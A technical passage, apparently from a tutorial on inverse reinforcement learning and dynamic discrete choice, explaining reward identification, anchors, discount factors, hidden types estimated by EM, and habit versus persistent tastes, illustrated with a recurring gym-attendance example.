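The observer knows everything on the right except V, and any function he substitutes for V gives a reward that reproduces the policy. With n states and k actions, there are nk unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so n rewards remain free. For Harold Zurcher's 90 mileage bins, 90 of the 180 rewards would be free without further assumptions. Kang traces the same result in DDC to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar.

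The investor and the enthusiast belong to one such family. The investor values being fit at 5 and going at −1.5. Let h be x when she is fit and 0 when she isn't. The formula then lowers the value of being fit to 5 − x and raises the reward for going to −1.5 + 0.9x. The last column of the table gives the prediction for when she starts cycling to work and stays fit whether or not she goes.

| x | Value of being fit | Reward for going | Goes now | Goes once she cycles |
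|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (investor) | 5 | −1.5 | 95% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 95% | 68% |
| 5 (enthusiast) | 0 | 3 | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | −5 | 7.5 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Since x can be any number, the predicted attendance after the change can be anything between 0 and 100%, and even unlimited data on her present behaviour would not narrow that range.

The predictions differ because the observer calculated the shaping term with the old transition probabilities. The enthusiast's reward of 3 equals the investor's −1.5 plus 4.5 for the fitness that going used to bring. If the observer knew this breakdown, he could remove the 4.5 when cycling makes it irrelevant, but he has only the total of 3.

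In the extreme case where h equals V, the new reward is log π(a|s), the logarithm of the choice probability, and the new V is zero in every state. In the gym example, the new reward is −0.05 for going and −3.05 for skipping, which is the enthusiast's reward minus a constant. Such a reward exists for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and it always fits perfectly. Because the new V is zero everywhere, a person with this reward would have no reason to prefer one future state to another. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that an estimated reward is what the person wants.

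### Questions that every member of the family answers alike

For some purposes it doesn't matter which reward in the family is the true one. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2026), van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus show that log π is enough to compare the values of any two policies, provided the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. The terms by which rewards in the family differ cancel over a whole history, except for h(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. That term shifts every policy's value by the same amount, so it doesn't affect comparisons.

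For example, a member who starts out unfit could always go or never go. If she always goes, the investor loses 1.5 every month and gains 5 a month from the second month on, for a discounted total of −15 + 45 = 30. The enthusiast gains 3 a month, which also has a discounted total of 30. Never going gives both of them 0. An observer who can't tell the two women apart still knows that each is better off by 30 if she always goes, measured in units of the taste shocks.

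He can also predict what happens if an option disappears, such as one of several gyms closing, because removing an option does not change the shaping terms of the others. The same reasoning applies to a known addition to the reward. If each visit earns a bonus worth 1, the advantage of going rises from 3 to 4 for both women. He needs to know the bonus in units of reward, and converting dollars into those units takes some evidence on how people respond to prices. A proportional change, however, affects the two women differently. If better equipment halves whatever members feel about going, the investor's −1.5 becomes −0.75 and her advantage rises to 3.75, while the enthusiast's advantage falls to 1.5.

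Even when a quantity is identified, an estimate of it from finite data can be biased. A flexible learner such as a neural network smooths the choice probabilities, and the resulting bias can exceed the sampling error, leaving an ordinary confidence interval centred on the wrong number. Van der Laan's group correct for this bias. They first calculate the quantity from the learner's estimates. Then they measure how far the actual choices depart from the estimated probabilities, weight each departure by how strongly the quantity depends on that probability, and add the average to their initial estimate.

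Suppose the member goes in 95.26% of a very large number of months, but the learner's smoothed estimate is 90%. The uncorrected advantage of going is log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. The correction is 0.9526/0.9 − 0.0474/0.1 ≈ 0.58, which raises the estimate to 2.78, much closer to the true 3. The remaining error is roughly proportional to the square of the learner's error, so it quickly becomes negligible as the learner improves. A further term corrects for errors in the transition probabilities.

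Van der Laan and colleagues prove that, with these corrections and the learner trained on separate histories, the intervals are valid in large samples. They assume that the softmax model holds, the discount factor is known and no action is too rare. The intervals allow for sampling error but not for errors in these assumptions.

### Assumptions that single out one reward

Predicting behaviour under new dynamics usually takes more. The standard solution in economics is the anchor action, which GLADIUS also needs. Kang gives Magnac and Thesmar's argument in three steps. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of zero in every state, the rearranged softmax becomes

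$$V(s)=-\log\pi(a_0\mid s)+\beta\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a_0)\,V(s')$$

V is the only unknown in this equation, which has only one solution. The observer solves for V, uses the choice probabilities to get every Q, and subtracts the discounted future value from each Q to get the reward.

Using skipping as the anchor for the gym records means assuming that its reward is 0 in both states. The member skips with probability 0.047, so V is 3.05/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 30.5 in both states, and the reward for going comes out at 3. These are the enthusiast's rewards, and the method gives them even if the member is really the investor. In that case, staying at home is worth 5 when she is fit and 0 when she isn't, so the anchor is false, and the forecast for when she cycles will be 95% instead of 18%.

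The anchor doesn't rule out any policy, so as far as fit is concerned, Kang is right to call it "a *normalization*, not a restriction". But Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, warn that it is "not completely innocuous" because it can change the model's counterfactual predictions, citing earlier results by Norets and Tang and by Kalouptsidi and colleagues. If a forecast involves new dynamics, the anchor needs as much defence as any other claim about what people like.

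Zurcher's problem has a more believable anchor, because replacing an engine plausibly costs the same at every mileage, and what happens afterwards doesn't depend on how worn the old engine was. Any shaping function h that differed between mileages would make replacement look more expensive at some mileages than at others. So once the observer assumes that the cost is constant and knows the discount factor, the rewards are fixed up to a constant. The company's invoices could confirm the assumption, but there is no similar record of what an evening at home is worth to someone.

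The anchor can also be an average, as in the work of Van der Laan's group, where the researcher fixes the mean reward in each state under a reference policy. That mean could come from a separate data set that includes recorded rewards.

Another approach restricts the form of the reward. Adversarial IRL trains a reward model to tell the expert's behaviour from an imitator's. It separates the reward from the shaping term by assuming that the reward depends only on the state. Kang shows that this works if transitions are certain, the states are suitably connected and training reaches its exact optimum. Cao and colleagues extend the identification result to uncertain transitions when there are enough distinct actions. In the gym example, a state-only reward means that going has no reward of its own. Being fit must then be worth 3.33, and predicted attendance after the switch to cycling is 50%.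 The same records support a forecast of 95% or 50%, depending on the assumption, but the investor's true attendance is 18%.

Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features helps only if the features exclude the shaping terms. For the gym, a natural choice is one weight on being fit and one on going, but every row of the table has that form, so the two weights remain undetermined. Rust's linear running cost, by contrast, excluded the shaping terms.

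### The same reward in different circumstances

More varied data can replace some of these assumptions. If the observer sees the investor both before and after she starts cycling, he can infer both her reward for going and the value she places on being fit. Once she cycles, going no longer affects her future, so her 18% attendance implies a reward of −1.5 for going. Her earlier advantage of 3 must then include 4.5 from future fitness, so being fit is worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

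Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Each environment has its own unknown V, and for every state and action the two must imply the same reward:

$$\log\pi_1+V_1(s)-\beta_1\sum_{s'}p_1V_1(s')=\log\pi_2+V_2(s)-\beta_2\sum_{s'}p_2V_2(s')$$

where each π and p refers to the same state s and action a. With n states there are 2n unknowns and one linear equation for each state–action pair. If the environments differ enough, the equations determine everything except a constant added to all rewards, which never affects behaviour in such a model. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn "enough" into a test that a computer can run, namely that the matrix of coefficients must have rank 2n − 1. It passed in all 100 of their randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions. It also passed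 on a grid of 100 squares where the only difference was how often a move went astray.

Cao and colleagues note that nearly identical environments magnify estimation errors, so passing the test is not enough in practice. Suppose that instead of cycling, the member gets a slightly more active job, which gives her a 2% chance of staying fit when she skips. The investor's attendance falls from 95.3% to 94.8%, and the enthusiast's doesn't change. The equations now identify the reward, but the gap in the investor's attendance would reach twice its standard error only after about 21,000 observed months in each job.

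Choices cannot reveal some differences between rewards, however many environments we observe. Rolland and colleagues prove this for problems with an *exogenous* variable, one that the person's actions don't affect, such as the weather. Adding 10 to the reward of every action on rainy days changes no choice, because no action brings or prevents rain. Such variables are common in economics, but we may still be able to forecast behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that the observed environments are enough to predict behaviour in a new one if and only if watching an expert in the new one would teach us nothing more about the reward.

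The researchers illustrate this with a grid in which wind pushes the traveller. Once four experts had faced different mixtures of wind, further experts added no information, and a reward fitted to the four gave the right behaviour under any other mixture. In a model of a firm's investment, productivity drifts for reasons outside the firm's control. Observing behaviour at two levels of volatility was not enough to identify the reward, because the rank was 552 and 799 was needed, but it was enough to predict behaviour at a third level, 15 times the higher of the two. When the researchers also required the reward to be a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the algorithm recovered the weights exactly. All of these results come from simulations with known transitions, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence of how accurate the method would be with real records.

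Observing people who plan differently can help identify a reward, just as observing different environments can. Suppose a second member has the investor's reward but a discount factor of 0.5. Her advantage from going is −1.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 1, so she goes 73% of the time. The observer compares the investor's advantage of 3 at a discount factor of 0.9 with her advantage of 1 at 0.5 and solves for both parts of the reward. To do this, he must know the discount factors. If he wrongly takes hers to be 0.7, he concludes that being fit is worth 10 and going is worth −6, instead of 5 and −1.5.

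A known end date also helps, because people have less of the future to consider as the date approaches. In the last month of the investor's membership, with no later benefits to consider, her attendance would drop to 18%. Cao and colleagues show that records of choices up to a known end date identify a reward that stays the same over time, if the actions vary enough in their effects and the observer knows the value of ending in each state. That value is hard to know here, since people still care about being fit after their membership ends.

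All these methods assume that the reward is the same in every environment or for every expert. If the observer compares members who cycle with members who don't, instead of following one woman through the change, the gap between 18% and 95% attendance may only mean that cyclists value the gym less.

### Identifying the discount factor

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how much people discount the future. In general, choices don't reveal the discount factor either. For any discount factor, the anchor method gives a reward that fits the choices perfectly. This is why two very different discount factors fitted Zurcher's records equally well under a flexible cost curve. Abbring and Daljord note that researchers usually fix the discount factor at a plausible value, such as 0.95.

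The alternative is an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that two states differ in what an action leads to but not in its immediate reward. Abbring and Daljord mention a study of textbook demand by Chevalier and Goolsbee (2009), who assumed that a book's expected resale price doesn't affect how useful it is this term. If students buy more readily when they expect a higher resale price, they must be looking ahead, and the size of the response indicates how far.

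Many economists believed that one such restriction determines the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord prove that in general it only narrows the possibilities to a finite set, leaving aside values very close to 1. An invented case shows why. Suppose an action has the same immediate reward in two states, but in the first it brings 2 more next period and 2 less the period after. The log-odds of choosing it then differ between the states by

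$$2\beta-2\beta^2$$

A very impatient person ignores both consequences, and for a very patient person they cancel out, so the response is strongest at intermediate levels of patience. The same response can therefore fit two values of the discount factor β. If the observed difference is 0.4, for example, β could be 0.28 or 0.72. A second restriction can determine which value is right. In stopping and renewal problems, such as engine replacement, one restriction is enough.

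An exclusion restriction, unlike an anchor, can be tested, because some patterns of choice are inconsistent with it at every discount factor. But the result still depends on an anchor and on a known distribution of the taste shocks. Abbring and Daljord point out that if the shocks can have any continuous distribution, every discount factor between 0 and 1 is possible again. People who give extra weight to the present have two discount parameters instead of one, and according to *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), identifying both requires at least two exclusion restrictions.

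### Transferring a reward to new dynamics

Even with a correct anchor, estimation errors carry over from the old environment to the new one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where experts demonstrate a task in one setting, such as a test track, and a machine must perform it in another, such as city streets. The obvious method estimates the reward on the track and then plans for the streets as if that estimate were exact, so any error in the estimate is carried into the plan.

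Their alternative solves the Bellman equations for both settings together. The track estimate can then adjust to what matters on the streets, and small errors in solving the track's equation cancel to a first approximation. Both methods still have other errors, including those from limited street data. The joint method also needs track data that cover the situations the machine will meet in traffic. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis patients were consistent with the theory.

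This makes better use of limited data but doesn't reduce the ambiguity in the reward. Hao and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same answer with unlimited data, and both start from an anchored reward. If that anchor is skipping the gym and its assumed reward is wrong, either method would predict with high confidence that the investor goes to the gym after she starts cycling.

### What a prior adds

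Bayesian IRL has the same problem. Observed choices don't change the relative probabilities that the prior gave to rewards in the same family, just as twelve renewals didn't change those of the investor's and the enthusiast's rewards.

This is easy to miss, because the posterior for each part of the reward can look informative. Let a be the value of being fit and b the reward for going. Suppose the observer gives each an independent normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. From unlimited data, he learns only that b + 0.9a = 3. His posterior for b has a mean of 1.66 and a standard deviation of 0.67, so he is 99% sure that the member enjoys going, even though b is −1.5 if she is the investor.

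The data determined only the sum of a and b. The split between them came from the prior, which gave two moderate values a higher probability than one large positive value and one negative one. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the posterior mean is still 1.66, but the 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 8.2. More records of the same kind would not narrow the interval.

A prior can still be useful if it is based on real knowledge, such as a survey in which most members say that they dislike exercise. The prior then serves as an anchor, and the forecast is only as good as the survey. An observer can check how much his conclusions depend on the prior by repeating the analysis with a different one. The advantage of 3 will stay the same, but the reward for going will change, and the forecast for the cyclist will change with it.

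## Hidden differences between people

Economists usually handle hidden differences by assuming that the population consists of a few hidden types, each with its own reward. Statisticians call such a model a *finite mixture*. Let ρ_m be the share of type m in the population. Each type solves its own soft Bellman equation, which gives it its own policy π_m. The likelihood of person i's history is then

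$$L_i=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\rho_m\prod_{t=1}^{T_i}\pi_m(a_{it}\mid s_{it})$$

The sum is outside the product because a person's type stays the same for the whole record. If the sum were inside, the formula would allow a gym member's type to change every month.

Suppose that half of the gym's members are regulars, who go in 90% of months, and half are occasional visitors, who go in 10%. Under the formula, the probability that a member goes every month for a year is 0.5 × 0.9¹² + 0.5 × 0.1¹² ≈ 0.14. If the sum is inside the product instead, every member has a 50% chance of going each month, and the probability falls to 0.5¹² ≈ 0.0002. Out of 1,000 members, about 141 would be expected to go every month in the first case, and probably none would in the second.

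The observer can also infer a member's type from her record. After one visit, the probability that she is a regular is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90. After two visits, it is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) ≈ 0.988. After one visit and one skipped month, it is back to 0.50. The predicted chance that she goes next month rises from 50% to 82% after one visit and 89% after two. This rise looks like a habit forming, although her own probability of going has stayed the same.

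The formula leaves out the transition probabilities, which is harmless if every type faces the same ones, as Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) assume in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*. If regulars also got fit faster, changes in fitness would be evidence of type too, and their probabilities would belong in the product. When the records begin partway through people's lives, the first recorded state can also be evidence of type. If the state is whether a member went last month, 90% of those who start in "went" are regulars, so the observer has to let the shares ρ_m depend on the first recorded state.

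### How many periods reveal a type

One month of records isn't enough to learn anything about types. Half of the members go, but half would also go if they were all alike and each tossed a coin. With two months, it is clear that the members differ, because 41% go both times, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses. But how they differ is still unclear, because a gym where 40% of members go in 99% of months and the other 60% go in 17% would have almost the same figures. A third month is enough to distinguish the two gyms, since 36.5% of members go all three times in the original gym and 39.1% in the alternative.

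Hiroyuki Kasahara and Katsumi Shimotsu worked out general conditions in 2009. Their argument assumes that taste shocks are independent over time. Given a person's type and recorded states, her choices in different periods are unrelated, so any association between periods that the recorded states don't explain must come from the types.

The gym shows how this works. Let P be the table of joint probabilities for the first two months, with going in the first row and column and skipping in the second. Let P_A be the same table counting only members who also go in the third month:

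$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.41&0.09\\0.09&0.41\end{pmatrix},\qquad P_A=\begin{pmatrix}0.365&0.045\\0.045&0.045\end{pmatrix}$$

Each type contributes one piece to P. It contributes the same piece to P_A, multiplied by its chance of going in the third month, so the eigenvalues of P_A P⁻¹ are those chances. Here they add up to 1 and multiply to 0.09, so they are 0.9 and 0.1. The observer has recovered both attendance rates without knowing any member's type or having a theory of what members want.

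A table with two rows can separate only two types. To separate more, the observer can use covariates, which are recorded conditions that vary, such as the monthly price. The table then has a row for each price, such as "went at a price of 20" and "went at a price of 30". Kasahara and Shimotsu showed that three periods are enough if the covariates take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough. If a price rise cut everyone's attendance in the same proportion, the new row would be a multiple of the old one and would not help separate the types. Without covariates, three types have five unknowns (two shares and three attendance rates) and each month adds only one new number, so the observer needs five months.

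The analyst needs still more periods if past choices affect present ones, because neighbouring months are then related even among people of the same type. He can still compare months that have another month between them if he holds the state in that middle month fixed. Kasahara and Shimotsu's result for this case requires six periods per person, and adding more people with shorter records doesn't make up for the missing periods.

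The result also recovers only choice probabilities. Each type has its own family of rewards that fit its choices equally well, so the observer needs an anchor for every type. People who want different things but behave alike, such as the investor and the enthusiast, end up in the same type.

### Estimating types without labels

If the observer knew everyone's type, he could estimate a reward for each group separately. If he knew the rewards, he could calculate everyone's type probabilities. He knows neither, so he guesses and then improves the two in turn. This is the *expectation-maximisation* (EM) algorithm. In 2011, Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller combined it with the conditional choice probability estimator, which avoids solving the soft Bellman equation for every guess. The observer starts with a guess for each type's share, choice probabilities and reward, and then goes through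 these steps:

1. Calculate the probability that person i belongs to type m by Bayes' rule:

$$u_{im}=\frac{\rho_m\prod_t\pi_m(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}{\sum_{k}\rho_k\prod_t\pi_k(a_{it}\mid s_{it})}$$

2. Set each type's share ρ_m to the average of u_im over everyone.
3. Estimate each type's choice probabilities from how often people take each action in each state, counting person i with weight u_im. (Alternatively, take them from the model at the latest rewards.)
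4. Use these probabilities to work out the future feature totals and taste shocks that a person of type m can expect. Then estimate the type's reward with a logit, again giving person i's choices weight u_im.
5. Return to the first step, and stop when the estimates no longer change.

Over three months, about 365 of every 1,000 members of the gym with regulars and occasional visitors go three times, 135 twice, 135 once and 365 never. If the observer first guesses that the two types are equally common and have attendance rates of 60% and 40%, the first step gives a member who went all three times a 77% probability of being a regular. The third step raises the regulars' estimated rate from 60% to 71%. In the following rounds it rises to 84% and 89%, then settles at 90%. With skipping as the anchor, going is worth log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 to a regular and −2.2 to an occasional visitor. A model with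 one type would estimate this value as 0, which would mean that members don't care whether they go or skip, though every member of this gym has a preference.

If the observer's starting guess gives both types the same attendance rate, the first step gives every member a 50% probability of each type, and the types stay identical in every later round.

The amount of calculation grows quickly with the size of the problem, because every round needs a separate planning calculation for each type. Chen and his co-authors reduce this work with an estimator called EM-NPL(q). Like the repeated estimation of Aguirregabiria and Mira, it replaces the choice frequencies with the probabilities that the latest estimates imply. It also stops each planning calculation after q steps instead of running it to the end.

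Chen and colleagues prove that unfinished calculations give an estimate numerically identical to the one from complete calculations, for any q of at least 1, if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the observer uses the equation that values a fixed policy. Each round continues the calculation from where the previous round stopped, so the rounds can converge only once the equation holds exactly. If the reward is not a weighted sum of features, stopping early changes the precision of the estimate by an amount that shrinks as q grows.

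In simulations of a single decision-maker, the saving was modest, at 7 to 26% of the running time for the best-suited solver. Chen and colleagues also applied the method to households' purchases of cola, fitting up to ten types in each of three income groups. Fitting ten types took 4.8 minutes on average, and the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of types. Assuming a single type understated households' response to prices by as much as 85%. The proof of convergence is only local, so the estimator still needs a reasonable starting guess.

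Adusumilli and Eckardt also combine EM with their temporal-difference estimator, so the method can handle hidden types when states are continuous, without a model of the transitions.

### Multiple intentions in IRL

Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues introduced EM to IRL in 2011, in a paper on learning from demonstrations with multiple intentions. *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering* (Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu, 2018) describes the method as taking the number of types as known and alternating between calculating type probabilities and solving a weighted IRL problem for each type. With maximum entropy IRL, for example, the program matches feature counts separately for each type, weighting each demonstration by its probability of belonging to that type.

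The formulas match the economists', but they are usually applied to each demonstration separately rather than to each person. This suits taxi trips, because the same driver may take the fast route for one passenger and the cheap route for the next. It wastes information if people's tastes are stable. For example, two one-month records of visits each have a 90% probability of coming from a regular when treated separately, but 98.8% when they are known to come from the same person.

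EM finds a solution that small changes can't improve, but it may not be the best one. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) shows how misleading such a solution can be. In its test problem, a traveller must cross a grid from bottom to top and prefers one of three kinds of ground, such as water or grass. The observer sees 100 journeys without knowing which preference was behind each. Over 100 randomly generated grids, solutions from random starting guesses predicted new journeys about as well as solutions from better guesses, but the rewards they inferred were much further from the true ones.

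| Starting guess | Rounds of EM | Poorness of fit to new journeys | Error in sorting journeys | Error in rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 17.2 | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| LiMIIRL | 3.4 | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| True types known | – | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

The difference in fit is well within the margin of error, so an observer who compared solutions only by how well they predict would have little reason to prefer the one with the better reward estimates.

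LiMIIRL clusters journeys with similar discounted feature counts, then fits a reward to each cluster to give EM a starting guess. Snoswell and colleagues prove that a simpler version, which uses each cluster's average counts as its reward weights, gives a near-optimal start if the types' typical journeys are far enough apart. "Near-optimal" here means that another round of EM would hardly change the type probabilities. This is evidence that EM has almost finished, but it doesn't guarantee that the rewards are right.

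They also applied the method to taxi trips in Porto, on a road network with 292,604 segments. A preliminary analysis suggested about three types. The types overlapped much more than the theory assumes, but the warm start still cut the average running time from 198 minutes to 68 without worsening the fit. Nobody knows the drivers' true rewards, so this test can't show whether the estimated rewards are accurate.

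Rajasekaran and colleagues drop the assumption that the number of types is known. In each round, a demonstration has some chance of starting a new type, and resampling removes types with few demonstrations. The algorithm takes one step per round towards each type's best reward instead of fully solving every IRL problem. It too converges only to a local optimum. They tested it on a grid and on simulated robot cars.

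Both this method and LiMIIRL assume that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks instead. One base network, shared by all types, converts the recorded features into a set of reward features, and a separate network for each type turns these into a reward. The program can add types as it revisits the demonstrations. Because the types share the base network, every demonstration helps determine which features matter, even if they matter to different degrees for different types. The method assumes known transition probabilities and a reward that depends only on the state. Bighashdel and colleagues report that it did better than two earlier methods, including that of Babeş-Vroman's group, on three simulated benchmarks.

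### A separate reward for everyone

With longer records, the observer can give each person her own reward and still learn from the others. Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that everyone's behaviour combines a few shared patterns. In their model, the log-odds of action a against a reference action for person i are

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0\mid s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

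Everyone shares the same patterns φ_j, but each person has their own weights W_ij. A population with M types is a special case with at most M patterns, in which people of the same type have the same weights.

Suppose there are three states and two patterns, with values (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). A person whose log-odds are 2 in the first state and −1 in the second has weights 2 and −1. Her log-odds in the third state are then 2 − 1 = 1, so she takes the action there 73% of the time, even if nobody has seen her in that state. The observer learned the patterns' values in the third state from other people, which would have been impossible if everyone he saw there had a weight of zero on the second pattern. Tran and colleagues therefore require the people seen in each state to differ enough in their weights.

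After estimating the patterns, the program converts each one into a reward and combines the rewards using each person's weights. The running time of the slowest step depends on the number of patterns, not the number of people. When the population grew from 8 to 128, the program's total running time less than doubled, while the running time of methods that fit each person separately grew roughly 16-fold.

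Tran and colleagues tested the method in three artificial worlds with known rewards. The table shows the correlation between estimated and true rewards in states where the observer had seen other people but not the person in question. The tests used 128 people, who made 500 decisions each.

| World | Shared patterns | Four types | Each person separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
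| Finding a way through four rooms | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Recommender whose users tire of a topic | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Shared patterns did at least as well as four types in every world. But the researchers built the rewards from four hidden preferences that vary from person to person, which favours shared patterns because their weights are continuous. A population with a few distinct groups might have suited types better. The guarantees are for an exact version of the method, but the experiments used a faster approximation that omits one term. The researchers report that omitting it made little difference to the inferred rewards.

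The model also assumes that everyone has the same average reward in each state under a reference policy, which serves as the anchor. If that policy is skipping the gym, the method assumes that an evening at home is worth the same to the investor and the enthusiast, whether or not they are fit. This is false for the investor, who values being fit in itself, and data from more people cannot correct the error.

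### Careers and serialised fiction

Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin's 1997 study of careers is among the best-known applications of hidden types. It used a national survey that followed nearly 1,400 white American men from the age of 16 for up to eleven years. Each year, a man could go to school, do white-collar work, do blue-collar work, join the military or stay at home. Keane and Wolpin assumed four types of men, who differ at 16 in their skill at each kind of work and in how much they value being at school or at home. Each man knows his own type and plans accordingly. Keane and Wolpin estimated that these hidden differences account for 90% of the variance in lifetime utility, a figure Chen and colleagues cite.

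The 90% figure is for a whole lifetime. The share that types explain in any one year can be much smaller, because lasting differences add up over the years while independent shocks largely average out. Suppose lasting differences make up a fifth of the variance in a single year's reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a fifty-year career, they make up about 89% of the variance in the discounted total. Keane and Wolpin's model is richer than this, because past work and schooling also raise later wages. The 90% also reflects differences in skills that affect wages, as well as differences in taste. And because a man's type at 16 reflects his family and schooling up to then, the figure doesn't show that these differences are inborn.

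Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, study readers of serialised fiction. At the end of an episode, a reader can pay for the next one, wait until it becomes free or give up the story. The best choice depends on how much she expects to enjoy later episodes, so the state has to include the text. Lee and colleagues extend adversarial IRL by adding hidden types of reader and letting the reward depend on the action, because paying takes money and waiting takes time, even at the same point in the same story.

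One study fitted a model to 15 months of reading and payment records from one platform. Two types of user, "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", accounted for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases. In the model's counterfactuals, free access could increase a user's later purchases, and changing the delays could shift reading towards paid episodes.

*Pay Now or Wait to Unlock?*, which Lee and Sudhir wrote with Vineet Kumar, provides some related evidence on delays that doesn't depend on a model of rewards. It compares readers before and after an American platform shortened the waits for 10,000 series. Reading increased, and moderate cuts could raise revenue, but drastic cuts could reduce paid reading. The effects varied with how strongly each episode drew readers on to the next. The study supports the general idea that readers weigh money against delay, but it doesn't test whether there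 are two types of reader.

The types are named for behaviour, not motives. A reader who waits may be patient, short of money, or not very interested in how the story ends. The label "Wait & Read" covers all three, although they would respond differently to a lower price.

### How many types, and are they real?

Adding a type never lowers the best achievable likelihood, because the new type can be identical to an old one, so the observer needs a rule for when to stop adding types. The usual significance test doesn't apply directly, because if the extra type has a share of zero, any reward for it fits the data equally well. Snoswell and colleagues suggest testing predictions on held-out data or using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each additional parameter. In the gym with 1,000 members, a third type would add two parameters, a share and an attendance rate. Under a common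 version of the criterion, the observer would add it only if it raised the log-likelihood by more than log 1000 ≈ 6.9. Bayesian methods can instead treat the number of types as another unknown.

None of these rules shows that the types exist. Suppose the gym has no types and members' attendance rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Over three months, a quarter of the members would never go, a quarter would go once, a quarter twice and a quarter three times. Two equally common types with attendance rates of 79% and 21% would produce the same split. Two types would therefore fit three months of records perfectly, even though the members form a continuous range.

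A fourth month would expose the error, because 20% of the members would go exactly twice, while the two types predict 16.7%. But the observer could repair the fit by adding a third type, and three types can match this population for up to five months. As the records get longer, he would keep adding types, even though the population has no distinct types. Kasahara and Shimotsu's result doesn't prevent this, because it assumes a finite number of types.

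Types can also stand in for a feature missing from the records. Rajasekaran and colleagues point out that when demonstrations fall into separate clusters, adding such a feature to the model may explain them all better. In Porto, Snoswell and colleagues reported that 85 to 90% of drivers seemed to prefer roads with higher speed limits, while other rewards favoured the eastern suburbs or smaller roads. They grouped trips rather than drivers, however, so the figure is a share of trips. The apparent preference for the eastern suburbs may partly reflect where passengers wanted to go.

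## Tastes that persist, habits and changing preferences

Hidden types are one explanation for why people repeat themselves. A member who went to the gym last month is likelier to go this month, because last month's visit suggests that she is a regular. But the visit may also have made the next one easier, or she may be in a keen phase that began in spring and will end by autumn. All three explanations fit into one formula for what person i gets from action a in month t:

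$$u_{it}(a)=r(s_{it},a)+\alpha_i(a)+\eta\,\mathbf{1}[a=a_{i,t-1}]+\omega_{it}(a)+\varepsilon_{it}(a)$$

The taste α_i stays fixed for the whole record. The number η is what she gains from doing the same as last month, so it measures *state dependence*, the effect of past choices on present rewards. The taste ω_it moves slowly, following ω_it = ρω_i,t−1 + ν_it, where ν_it is new each month and ρ, between 0 and 1, is the share that carries over. The usual taste shock, ε_it, is drawn afresh each month.

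In *Dynamic Choice Models*, Bierlaire, Frejinger and Hillel (2021) build a general model that includes fixed tastes, habits and planning. They note that most researchers let habit depend only on the previous choice, because each extra month of memory uses up another month at the start of each person's record.

### When repetition looks like habit

Nobody has a habit in the gym where half of the members are regulars, who go in 90% of months, and half are occasional visitors, who go in 10%. But if A is going and B is skipping, the share of members who choose A again after choosing it once is

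$$P(A\text{ after }A)=\frac{0.5\times0.9^2+0.5\times0.1^2}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.1}=\frac{0.41}{0.5}=0.82$$

By the same calculation, only 18% choose A after B. An observer who assumes everyone shares one reward, and who includes the last choice in the state, would conclude that repeating a choice is worth log(0.82/0.18) ≈ 1.52 to each person, when its true value is 0. Allowing for foresight doesn't correct this error, because A and B are symmetric here, so neither leads to a better future than the other.

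The economist James Heckman called this pattern *spurious* state dependence, in contrast to *true* state dependence, where the past choice itself changes what happens next. He studied employment, where people without a job this year are more likely than others to be without one next year. Employers may take the gap as a bad sign, or these people may have had poorer prospects all along.

The difference matters for temporary interventions. Suppose a promotion brings in every member for one month. If the 82% and 18% come from habit, attendance is 82% the next month, then 70%, then 63%, and gradually returns to 50%. This adds about 889 visits per 1,000 members after the promotion ends. If the figures come from fixed types, attendance returns to 50% at once. A manager who mistook fixed types for habit would therefore overestimate later visits by about 889 per 1,000 members.

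Longer records help to tell the explanations apart. The table compares three gyms where members have an 82% chance of going if they went the month before and an 18% chance if they didn't. In the gym with drifting tastes, members go in 95% of months when they are in a keen phase and 5% when they aren't. Each month they have a 10.5% chance of changing phase.

| Last two months, older first | Fixed types | Drifting tastes | Habit |
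|---|---|---|---|
| Went, went | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| Skipped, went | 50% | 69% | 82% |
| Went, skipped | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| Skipped, skipped | 11% | 15% | 18% |

With fixed types, only the number of past visits matters, not their order. With a one-month habit, only the last month matters. With drifting tastes, every month matters, but recent months matter more.

Real people may combine all three, and then the observer has to make assumptions about how long a habit lasts. A habit that depended on the last two months could reproduce any column of the table exactly.

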